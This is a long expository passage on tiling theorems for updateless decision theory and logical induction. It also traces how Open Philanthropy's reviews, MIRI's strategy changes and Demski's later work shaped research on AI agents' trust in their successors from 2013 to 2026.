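The agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

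Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that takes the result into account refuses. That agent has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay, while an updateless agent doesn't, because it already pays even after seeing heads.

There are two versions of the theory. Both use the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it had before observing anything.

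- UDT 1.0 takes each observation o separately and chooses the action a with the highest E(u | my response to o is a), where E(u | ...) is the expected utility given the statement after the bar.
- UDT 1.1 considers all the responses together and chooses the policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π).

Dai introduced the second version after noticing that the first can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of its choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules in both rounds.

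UDT 1.1 compares the possible policies and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 has to guess what it does in the other round, and it presses red whenever its prior gives more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red there. At 90 per cent, for example, red is worth $4.50 and green $1. With such a prior, it presses red in both rounds and ends up with $5.

### When one calculation settles everything

The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1 and needs a single assumption, which Demski and colleagues call policy fairness. Policy fairness means that the expected utility of a policy depends only on its effective policy. An environment may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could walk in another direction, but not for running on one kind of processor or being written in a particular programming language. Every tiling theorem needs some assumption like this, because otherwise an environment could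 punish agents for keeping their own design.

The result follows directly from fairness, because a policy that rewrites the agent has the same effective policy as one that only acts as if it had rewritten the agent. The two therefore have equal expected utility, and the agent never strictly prefers a policy that rewrites it. It might still choose one in a tie, but its outward behavior would be the same.

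Demski and colleagues do not find this theorem very satisfying, because no decision point in it trusts another. A single calculation chooses every response, and an agent that repeats the calculation each time it acts still does no real reasoning about its other moments. A powerful agent could not choose this way either. Thirty yes-or-no observations can occur in more than a billion combinations, and with two possible responses to each combination, the number of policies has more than 300 million digits. An agent in the real world has to do some new thinking when it encounters a situation, so the theorem does not satisfy the Vingean principle.

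### Trust that comes from an assumption

UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it chooses each response while uncertain about the others, but it cannot always tile. In the first round of the button game, an agent that expects to press red in the second round would rightly press green and rewrite itself to press green again, since this is worth $10.

The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming policy coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each response in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's own response when the agent judges it separately. The button game violates this assumption when the prior favors red, because pressing green twice is the better policy but pressing green in a single round looks worse.

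Suppose now that UDT 1.0 strictly prefers to rewrite itself in some situation.

1. By policy fairness, the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy.
2. By policy coordination, the effective policy's response in this situation looks at least as good as the rewrite.
3. That response is not a rewrite, which contradicts the supposition.

Demski and colleagues object that the agent's self-trust depends too much on coordination here. The agent trusts itself because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good, not because of anything about how it decides.

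The assumption also doesn't ensure that the agent's decisions are good. Suppose a button needs to be pressed on some day, and any day will do. An agent using UDT 1.0 thinks each of its future choices is as uncertain as a coin toss. It is then sure that some later self will press the button, so pressing and waiting both have an expected utility of 1, and it may break every tie by waiting. Policy coordination holds because no single response ever looks better than another. The theorem therefore applies and the agent tiles, seeing no reason to rewrite itself even though it never presses the button.

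### An agent that reasons about its own choices

The third theorem is an attempt to derive UDT 1.0's trust in itself from how it makes decisions. It replaces the earlier assumptions with five new ones. They are easier to follow in an example with two decisions, one on Monday and one on Tuesday, where the agent could rewrite itself on Monday to control what it does on Tuesday.

1. *Limited self-modification.* A rewrite fixes exactly one other response, and the response it fixes cannot be another rewrite.
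2. *Fine-grained fairness.* Rewriting on Monday so as to take action X on Tuesday is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite on Monday and then taking X on Tuesday.
3. *Faith in joint argmax.* ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.) Some pair of actions, one for each day, has the highest expected utility. The agent must expect at least as much from a plan that describes the Tuesday action only as "Tuesday's part of the best pair" as it does from the best pair itself.
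4. *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the Tuesday action that looks best on its own is also Tuesday's part of the best pair.
5. *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that on Tuesday it will take whichever action looks best on its own. It need not know which action that is.

The proof starts with any rewrite available on Monday and shows that some ordinary Monday action is worth at least as much.

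1. By fine-grained fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as a pair of ordinary actions, one on Monday and one on Tuesday.
2. This pair is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than some ordinary Monday action together with "Tuesday's part of the best pair".
4. By action coordination, the agent can replace that description with "whatever looks best on Tuesday".
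5. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will do whatever looks best on Tuesday, so the condition adds nothing and can be dropped. What remains is the expected utility of an ordinary Monday action.

This is closer to what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. The agent does not know what it will do later, but it knows the rule it will use to choose, and it concludes from that rule that it does not need to interfere.

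Action coordination still excludes the button game when the prior strongly favors red, but allows it when the agent gives more than a one-third chance to pressing green in the other round. An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues put in an appendix, required that learning one response never change which other response is best. The button game never meets this condition, whatever the prior, because the best match for red is red and the best match for green is green.

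The limit on rewrites is severe, as they acknowledge. A real redesign would change an agent's responses to countless observations at once, but a rewrite here can change its response to only one. They expect a better theorem could relax the limit a great deal, but some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences. Eisenstat's theorem for inductors had a similar restriction, since the rival program took over for only a fixed number of days.

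### Knowing the value of a move before choosing it

The third assumption troubles Demski and colleagues most. It requires the agent to expect "whatever turns out to be best" to be worth at least as much as the best option, before it has worked out which option is best. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be without knowing which move you will make. The assumption is much stronger than the harmless claim it resembles, that the best option has the highest value.

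For example, suppose a chess program has three moves available, and its analysis will give them winning chances of 40, 70 and 50 per cent. Before the analysis, the program might reasonably expect its best move to win about 60 per cent of the time, but the assumption requires it to expect at least 70. If the analysis were going to give 40, 55 and 50 instead, the program would need to expect only 55. Its initial estimate must therefore be either as good as the one its analysis will produce or an overestimate.

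This is why they say the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. The parent does not have to predict its successor's action, which is what the principle literally forbids. But a parent that can evaluate its successor's choices as accurately as the successor can has already done much of the successor's thinking.

The assumption plays much the same role as soundness did for the proof-based agent. It lets the agent infer "I will do as well as the best plan I can see now" from "I will take what looks best on Tuesday". Löb's theorem does not make this inference inconsistent, so the agent can make it. But the 2025 theorem assumes the inference without explaining how an agent with limited time to think could come to accept it.

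The step is also easier than it would be for a smarter successor. Both decisions use the same prior, so Monday's agent trusts a Tuesday agent that shares its beliefs exactly. A successor that had learned to judge better would sometimes disagree with its parent. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors covers a later self with better judgment, but only in the limit and without decisions. No theorem yet covers decisions by an agent whose successor has better judgment.

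### What a more realistic theorem would need

The third theorem refers to the agent's expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues think the 2013 framework of Christiano and his co-authors could handle this self-reference without contradiction. The framework would improve the result but leave it somewhat unrealistic, because nobody can compute the probabilities.

Another possible difficulty is that an agent with the 2013 probabilities could usually work out which action it will take if it knows its own decision rule. The 2013 principle would then not constrain what it expects from the other actions. The theory requires an agent that is still uncertain of its own choice, which is a reason to prefer logical induction.

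Logical induction does not support a suitable version of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation by then. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto found extra conditions that allow some version of the theory, but Demski and colleagues describe that version as not very good in the later paper, and it led to no tiling theorem.

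They want an agent that can recover from a bad start, and they illustrate this with a variation on Omega's coin. The coin is now biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. If 99 of 100 practice tosses land heads, the chance of heads on the real toss is about 98 per cent.

In one version, Omega asks only what the agent would do after seeing these practice tosses. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of heads is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Here an agent that pays loses about $8 on average, so it should refuse. In the other version, Omega looks at what the agent would do after every possible set of practice tosses and pays out in proportion to how often the agent would pay. The agent should pay no matter what tosses it has seen, as it would with a fair coin.

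UDT 1.1 gets both cases right, using the evidence when Omega's prediction depends on it and ignoring it otherwise. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a post by Soto, makes the related point that an updateless agent may well let its later actions depend on later information if, by its prior, it expects better results from doing so. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, normally using them and ignoring them only for a good reason. They do not yet know how to achieve this, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking.

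One answer is to treat the agent's whole list of beliefs as its observation. But an inductor cannot price a sentence that states its whole price list, because that sentence is longer than any on the list. In unpublished work, Eisenstat proposed a fix he called Bayesian Logical Induction. It starts with an inductor whose prices obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not" every day. It keeps the prices of short sentences, apart from rounding, and adds rules that set the probabilities of the very long ones. Today's probability for φ, given that tomorrow's price list will be Q, must equal the price of φ in Q. Today's price for φ must also equal the average of its prices on all the possible lists for tomorrow, weighted by the lists' probabilities. The change from one day to the next is then an ordinary update on which list turned up, and updateless decision theory can use the list as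 an observation.

The rules allow the agent to make unreasonable forecasts of its own prices. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent would satisfy them even if it were certain that tomorrow's prices would be the same as today's, in which case it would consider any change impossible. The equation between today's price and tomorrow's average holds exactly, unlike the theorem on expected future expectations, because of how the construction defines the probabilities of long sentences. This exactness does not make the inductor learn any faster.

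They conjecture that two more requirements would help produce a tiling theorem. First, the expected sum of two quantities should equal the sum of their expectations. Second, an agent that believes a general claim should believe its instances to a similar degree, even when the instances are very long sentences. They do not prove that these requirements are enough.

### After March 2025

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the assumption that rewrites belong to a special class of actions and always succeed. In the new model, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its own computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage itself by accident as well as on purpose. Demski (2026) calls it "an incremental improvement" in *Understanding Trust Project Update*.

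The idea came from Garrabrant, who heard Demski speak about the earlier theorems and suggested improving them by letting the different instances of an updateless agent communicate. Demski (2025) writes in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* that his first proof sketch, which was very informal, was incorrect. He discarded several drafts and used the work to test how much the AI model Claude 4 could help with the details.

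*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript that builds on the third theorem, tries to weaken faith in joint argmax, the assumption that Demski and his co-authors liked least. It first points out that the theorem's proof uses this assumption only once, so if the agent undervalues "whatever turns out to be best" by some amount, the conclusion is wrong by at most that amount. It then describes a learning agent whose average error shrinks to zero.

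As before, the error could still be large on the day of a rewrite. If the error is at its maximum on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero on all other days, then it is at its maximum on 100 of the first 10,000 days. The average error over those days is 1 per cent of the maximum, and the average falls toward zero as more days pass.

The manuscript also has to assume that the agent's choice at one decision gives no evidence about its choice at another. In one of its examples of what can go wrong otherwise, action A is worth more than B on Monday whatever the agent does on Tuesday. A is worth 0.9 and B 0.8 if the Tuesday action is good, and A is worth 0.2 and B 0.1 if it is bad. If the agent believes that choosing A goes with the bad Tuesday action and choosing B with the good one, it expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so it picks B. Assuming independence rules out this belief, but independence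 is awkward to assume for two choices by the same program.

The manuscript avoids the assumption by having the agent explore, trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often but more and more rarely. The agent does not need to try any rewrites. Fairness lets it learn what each one is worth by trying the rewrite's harmless twin and then taking the action that the rewrite would have forced. This answers part of the objection to exploring by random self-modification. However, the agent must still face the same decisions repeatedly, and some ordinary actions are as hard to undo as a rewrite. The result also keeps the rule that a rewrite changes only one response.

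Demski has since changed what he is trying to prove. He had written in *Seeking Collaborators* that researchers could completely solve tiling under logical uncertainty without learning much about when people can trust AI systems. In *Abram Demski*, an undated MATS profile for research fellows, he gives lower priority to perfecting decision theory and returns to agents that update on what they learn. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. The self-trust theorem does not cover this case, because the two inductors are different. Another MATS profile of Demski calls even an agent's trust in itself "already difficult".

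## How the verdicts entered research agendas, 2013 to 2026

Researchers have changed what they want from this work several times, most recently when Demski turned from an agent's trust in itself to people's trust in AI systems. A few of these changes followed published judgments of the results. Others came with new staff, new funding or a new view of how much time remained before AI became dangerous, and are much harder to connect to the results on self-trust.

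### One topic out of six

MIRI spent its early years, as the Singularity Institute, mostly writing about the risks of AI and co-hosting a conference series. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main activity. The tiling agents paper and the probabilistic reflection principle both date from that year, so trust in successors was one of the first problems MIRI worked on in its new program.

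By the end of 2014, reflection was one of six topics in Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda. They grouped four under highly reliable agent designs: realistic models of the world, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. The other two were designing AI systems that accept correction and teaching them what to value. They chose problems that people could make progress on right away, that few others were studying, that would help make AI safe rather than just more capable, and that nobody could safely leave to AI systems. Reflection fits the last criterion well, because an AI that misjudges its successors would be a poor choice for working out how to judge them.

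They also thought it prudent to check reflection separately. An agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors, so in principle a complete theory of logical uncertainty would be enough. But people make mistakes, and the effect of a self-improving system depends on how it reasons about its own changes.

The first clear trace of a verdict is in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. It cites the failure of one attempted solution, described in Fallenstein's report on the button that nobody presses, as a reason to keep working on the Löbian obstacle.

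### Five results for a funder

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization with AI risk among its priorities, considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. That would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers at an institute with a budget of about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy's staff found MIRI's research unusually hard to evaluate, since it did not fit neatly into any academic subfield, and they organized an extensive review. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months:

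1. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, about a logic that can reason about its own proofs.
2. An unfinished draft by Kosoy on "optimal predictors", a notion of good approximation for hard computations.
3. *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares.
4. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor.
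5. Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, and only the first concerned reflection. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff, and it wanted to avoid older work on which Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have collaborated with MIRI. The work on the 2013 reflection principle fit that description and was also too old for the 18-month window, so nobody reviewed it.

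The other technical advisers were Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four advisers reviewed each written paper, and Open Philanthropy commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. It had trouble finding people with the right background for the reflection paper, so that paper got only one outside review. MIRI had asked for secrecy about logical induction, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer, heard about it in person and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

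The panel was knowledgeable but not neutral, since Christiano and Steinhardt had already argued publicly that the Löbian obstacle might not matter for real AI. If their doubts reappear in the anonymous reviews, they are not new evidence. However, Open Philanthropy reported that Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work.

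### What the reviewers thought of the reflection paper

Higher-order logic (HOL) is a language in which computers can check mathematical proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar described HOL within HOL itself and built a tool that automatically proves theorems of this form: if a formula has a proof that assumes n nested inaccessible cardinals (very large infinite sets), then the formula is true, provided that n + 1 of them exist. A program that assumes seven such sets can therefore accept the proofs of a new version that assumes six. The tool thus implements the ladder of theories in software. The paper also applied the tool to model polymorphism, one of MIRI's partial solutions to the obstacle. A motivating example was an operating system that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file.

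The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) thought Fallenstein and Kumar's system was the first to support towers of such reasoning to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results "an important milestone" towards analyzing systems that partly understand themselves. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on any self-updating program, and they seemed not to have built a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which such a program would need. The reviewer recommended a follow-up project around one specific piece of software.

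The two internal reviewers were asked a different question, whether the work would make AI safer, and both doubted that the obstacle was real. One agreed with Christiano's essay on stable self-improvement because reflection seemed unlikely to be a problem for a probabilistic reasoner that judges its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. The reviewer also thought developers were unlikely ever to understand the reasoning of practical AI systems well enough to prove strong claims about them. This reviewer still thought that anyone who considered the question closed had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument, and rated the paper about as promising as other AI safety research.

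The other internal reviewer considered it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than usual for safety. They expected future AI to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helps. They thought there were easier solutions even for an AI that proved theorems. It could start with enough reflection axioms for any finite number of successors, or improve its components separately while each kept some weak property.

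These reviews barely address the probabilistic approach. The paper used proofs throughout, and the reviewer's claim that a probabilistic reasoner would escape the obstacle was a prediction based on the reviewer's own analysis. Armstrong had found no Löb theorem for probabilities, but Fallenstein's probabilistic agent still procrastinated. Unlike the reviewer's reasoner, however, that agent did not learn from its record.

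### Objections that also apply to logical induction

Logical induction grew out of the two papers on logical uncertainty, so their reviews bear more directly on probabilistic self-trust. *Inductive Coherence* gives a program whose probabilities come to respect the logical relations between sentences the longer it runs. One outside reviewer asked how this would help someone who had to decide after a short time, and strongly suspected that no algorithm could tell how far the current estimate was from its final value. Garrabrant and colleagues proved something very similar for logical inductors, which is why the self-trust theorem doesn't give the day from which an agent can rely on it.

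An internal reviewer distinguished a reasoner's strength from its safety. A system that misses some patterns could be safe if it is suitably uncertain about what it cannot prove, while a system with MIRI's guarantee could be dangerous, because the guarantee allows it to be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct this with more computation. The reviewer's example of good research was double Q-learning, which corrects a specific fault in a popular method for training AI systems by reward. The original method systematically overestimates how good situations are, which in a reasoning system could mean overconfidence.

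The paper on delays concerns predicting computations whose answers arrive later and later. If the answer to question n takes eⁿ steps, a forecaster has seen only six answers by step 1,000, so it cannot learn which of several experts to follow. The paper shows that the forecaster can still succeed if one of the experts is already the best possible. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof, and another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

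Before the reviews, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts of what the reviewers would conclude. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes these forecasts along with MIRI's replies.

| Paper | Forecast for outside reviews: bad / middling / good | What outside reviewers concluded |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% / 65% / 10% | Impressed; wanted a case study |
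| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | One uninterested in the results, one "not extremely impressed" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | One found gaps in the proof, one saw very little new |

The reflection paper did better with its outside reviewer than Soares had thought likely. He had given a 55 per cent chance of a bad verdict on its importance to AI risk, and the internal reviews were doubtful on that point. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delay paper incorrect. Taylor later uploaded clarifications of the proof, and Soares conceded that the original had been "a bit lax".

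### The grant that MIRI got

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda. It also reached a particularly tentative conclusion that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers judged the reviewed work as a whole comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that such research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

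It recommended $500,000 instead of the larger sum. Its reasons were uncertainty about its own assessment, MIRI's early role in explaining the problem of aligning AI with human values, the benefit of having researchers with unusual views, and the staff time MIRI had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date and said the money would support both its existing agenda and a newer one on machine learning.

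MIRI had announced the machine learning agenda in May 2016, about four months before the grant, and planned to spend a significant part of its research time on safe systems descended from present-day methods. No document shows that the reviewers' doubts prompted the new agenda, though the timing is suggestive. Open Philanthropy thought the agenda might improve its opinion of MIRI, and its staff did not claim to have prompted it. Progress in deep learning would have given MIRI a reason to study machine learning regardless of anyone's view of the Löbian obstacle.

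### MIRI's replies

Soares agreed with much of the criticism. He wrote that practical advanced AI "will almost certainly not be logic-based", and that principled probabilistic reasoners would probably not face problems like those of proof-based agents, since people more or less manage to trust themselves. He described the research as an attempt to turn that intuition into mathematics, and cited logical induction as a recent success.

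Soares said that the work on reflection in formal logic was "mainly aimed" at understanding deductively limited reasoning, in which an agent cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows. MIRI used logic because it has good tools for expressing claims about programs, such as "this program outputs 7". Reflection was a special case in which even very general theories of ideal agents plainly do not apply.

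He did not accept that rules of thumb would avoid the difficulty. A rule of thumb approximates some ideal method, and if the ideal method fails when it reasons about itself, the approximation will probably not do well either. The trick behind liar sentences does not depend on a system being built from logic. MIRI had tried one easier way out, improving components separately, and it did not help. Another, a finite supply of self-trust, does work in a sense, but MIRI was not planning to run agents that prove theorems in arithmetic. He regarded the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in theories of reasoning, and thought that treating the symptom would not reveal the gap.

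This was a smaller change than it may appear. Soares and Fallenstein had already presented formal proof as a model of reasoning rather than a design for real agents. They had also suggested that an AI might need something like formal verification for its most dangerous self-modifications, an idea that Soares no longer stressed in 2016. He wrote that building practical AI out of reflective theorem provers was "in no way the goal". The reviews prompted a clearer statement of MIRI's purpose, but there is no sign that they changed that purpose.

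Soares thought his real disagreement with the advisers came from two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than they were about aligning smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could influence what kind of powerful AI came first. Neither belief depends on the Löbian obstacle, so a better theorem about self-trust would not have settled the argument.

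Yudkowsky had added a reason to discount an unimpressed review. He expected techniques that work in a real AI to have very simple cores, which readers would think they could have invented. When MIRI's solution looked difficult, he took this as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the problem. This may be right, but it leaves outsiders with little to go by, because difficult mathematics would then be no evidence of progress, and simple mathematics could be either a success or trivial.

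Kumar began a project to extend the HOL work, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on AI risk. Soares reported that progress was slow because HOL itself needed development. He hoped the project would encourage the people who build theorem provers to make tools for systems that change over time.

### A positive review and a larger grant

Open Philanthropy had warned in 2016 that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for MIRI for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed the support sooner than expected, recommending $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, a little less than the annual sum it had declined to give a year earlier. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

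Open Philanthropy attributed the decision largely to one very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher who was regarded as outstanding in the field and was also interested in AI safety. It had found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It also worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, since it had by then made several others in the area.

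This is the best documented case in which a judgment of one of these results changed what happened to the research. The judgment was of logical induction as a whole, and Open Philanthropy did not mention the self-trust theorem. The review persuaded Open Philanthropy that MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, partly because the work was so unlike other AI safety research, but the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical.

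### Dewey's estimates

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. It covered all of the highly reliable agent design work, including theories of learning, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. He gave no separate estimate for reflection.

His reasoning went roughly as follows.

1. He doubted that such theories would apply to the first advanced AI systems, and put the chance at about 25 per cent. He knew of no case in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped to find or fix a problem in a real AI system.
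2. The work had won few strong advocates among AI researchers, fewer than he would expect if it were very promising. Together with the first point, this left about a 20 per cent chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help people to build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research.
3. Other research looked more promising to him, with about 75 per cent confidence. He had in mind especially AI that learns to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that succeeded, there would be little left for MIRI's theories to add, so he lowered the 20 per cent to about 10.

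He considered the 10 per cent figure the relevant one for funding decisions. It is not low for research on a possible catastrophe, and he was glad to support some of the work, partly because so few others would. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing the idea and was ambivalent about funding its expansion.

Dewey's third step is open to question because an AI that learns from human reasoning may still have to judge a successor that reasons in ways no person has demonstrated. Fallenstein's doubts about testing were about exactly such cases. Dewey acknowledged that safely scaling up learned reasoning might be much harder than he assumed, and that logical uncertainty might be necessary after all. He also expected some of his estimates to be wrong, since colleagues and MIRI's staff had disputed several of them.

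Soares called the account a decent summary of why MIRI prioritized the research, but changed its emphasis. He thought the most likely result of a serious flaw in an AI's design was a system that did not work, and he did not expect every flaw to cause a catastrophe. He was more concerned about early choices that look small and later cause serious problems. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security holes. Soares hoped for a theory that would help people avoid such mistakes, as probability theory helps designers of machine learning methods.

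### Trust in successors within "Embedded Agency"

Demski and Garrabrant reorganized MIRI's research problems in *Embedded Agency*, published in 2018 and 2019. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it is smaller than that world and can change itself or break. Vingean reflection became part of a larger topic called robust delegation, the problem of how an agent can hand its goals to a more intelligent successor. The first agent has to trust a successor it cannot outthink, and the successor has to serve the goals of an agent that may be confused or easy to manipulate. Löb's theorem makes that trust harder to establish, but serving those goals would be difficult even for agents that had completely solved self-trust.

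Garrabrant has said that he arrived at this arrangement by starting from problems that MIRI was already working on, mostly from the years when Fallenstein led the research, and trying to say why anyone should care about them. He believes that the text did not mention AI before an editor worked on it. So the obstacle lost its separate heading because he had found a more general description of the problem, and in his account he does not mention dissatisfaction with the results.

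Staff changes are another explanation. Garrabrant divides the work into a period under Yudkowsky up to 2013, one under Fallenstein from 2014 to 2016, and his own from 2017, and says that almost all the people changed each time. He says the focus moved from reflection to embedded agents and then to abstraction, the question of how a small mind can hold a useful picture of a large world. He thinks these topics flow into one another, and that researchers may have chosen the models that suited their skills. The program averaged perhaps four publicly active researchers over a decade, so one person's interests could redirect it.

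John Wentworth, who runs his own research program on agency, is one of the few people to explain why they don't start with reflection. He thinks reflection will be easier to analyze once researchers understand simpler matters, such as what goals are and how abstraction works. He would also distrust any solution to the tiling problem that came without progress on those foundations. Garrabrant agreed with him, but considered reflection more central to agency than Wentworth did.

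Critics and defenders of this research often meant different things by success. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four arguments for the research. The most modest is that it produces some useful knowledge. The second, which people at MIRI call deconfusion, is that nobody can align advanced AI while basic ideas such as agency remain unclear, so clarifying them helps even if no exact theory results. The third is that an exact theory would let people build at least one safe AI from the ground up. The fourth is that such a theory would let them predict the behavior of any AI, including one they did not design.

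The objection that real AI will not reason by proof weakens the hope of predicting how any AI will behave much more than it weakens the argument for deconfusion, since a model can clarify a question without resembling the systems people build. This helps explain why Soares could agree with so much of the reviewers' case and keep working on the problem. The deconfusion argument also makes the research hard to refute, because a researcher who wants only to become less confused can count a failed theorem as progress, as MIRI did with the 2013 logic.

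### New directions and a change of strategy

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI had been pursuing several new lines of research alongside its agent foundations work, and that it would keep most results private by default. He described the general aim as deconfusion. The new lines sought, among other things, ways to build AI whose reasoning people could understand. Because of MIRI's secrecy, outsiders cannot tell how much the results on self-trust influenced this research. Work on embedded agents continued in public.

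Two years later MIRI reported limited progress on these newer lines of research, and said that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in them to make them the institute's main effort. This verdict applied to the private research, not to logical induction or the Löbian obstacle.

The largest change came in January 2024, when MIRI put public policy and communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and wanted governments to stop the race towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team later that year.

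This reasoning applies to almost every kind of alignment research. Someone who believes little time is left has reason to stop working on a theory that will take decades, even if the work is going well. Open Philanthropy's advisers made a related point in 2016 when they tied their doubts to the possibility that deep learning would produce transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the leading AI systems, which strengthens their objection. But no document shows that the failures of the 2013 logic, or the limits of the self-trust theorem, led MIRI to change its strategy.

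### Who works on it in 2026

The most visible work on the problem now comes from Demski and his collaborators, who have continued the project behind *Understanding Trust*. They publish drafts and updates online and recruit through research fellowships and small workshops. They do not work under an institute that has made successor trust part of its official agenda. Their work builds partly on Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction.

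Demski's reason for changing direction is better documented than the reasons for most of the earlier shifts. After several years of work on the problem, he doubted that researchers would learn much about trusting AI systems from the tiling theorem he had been trying to prove.
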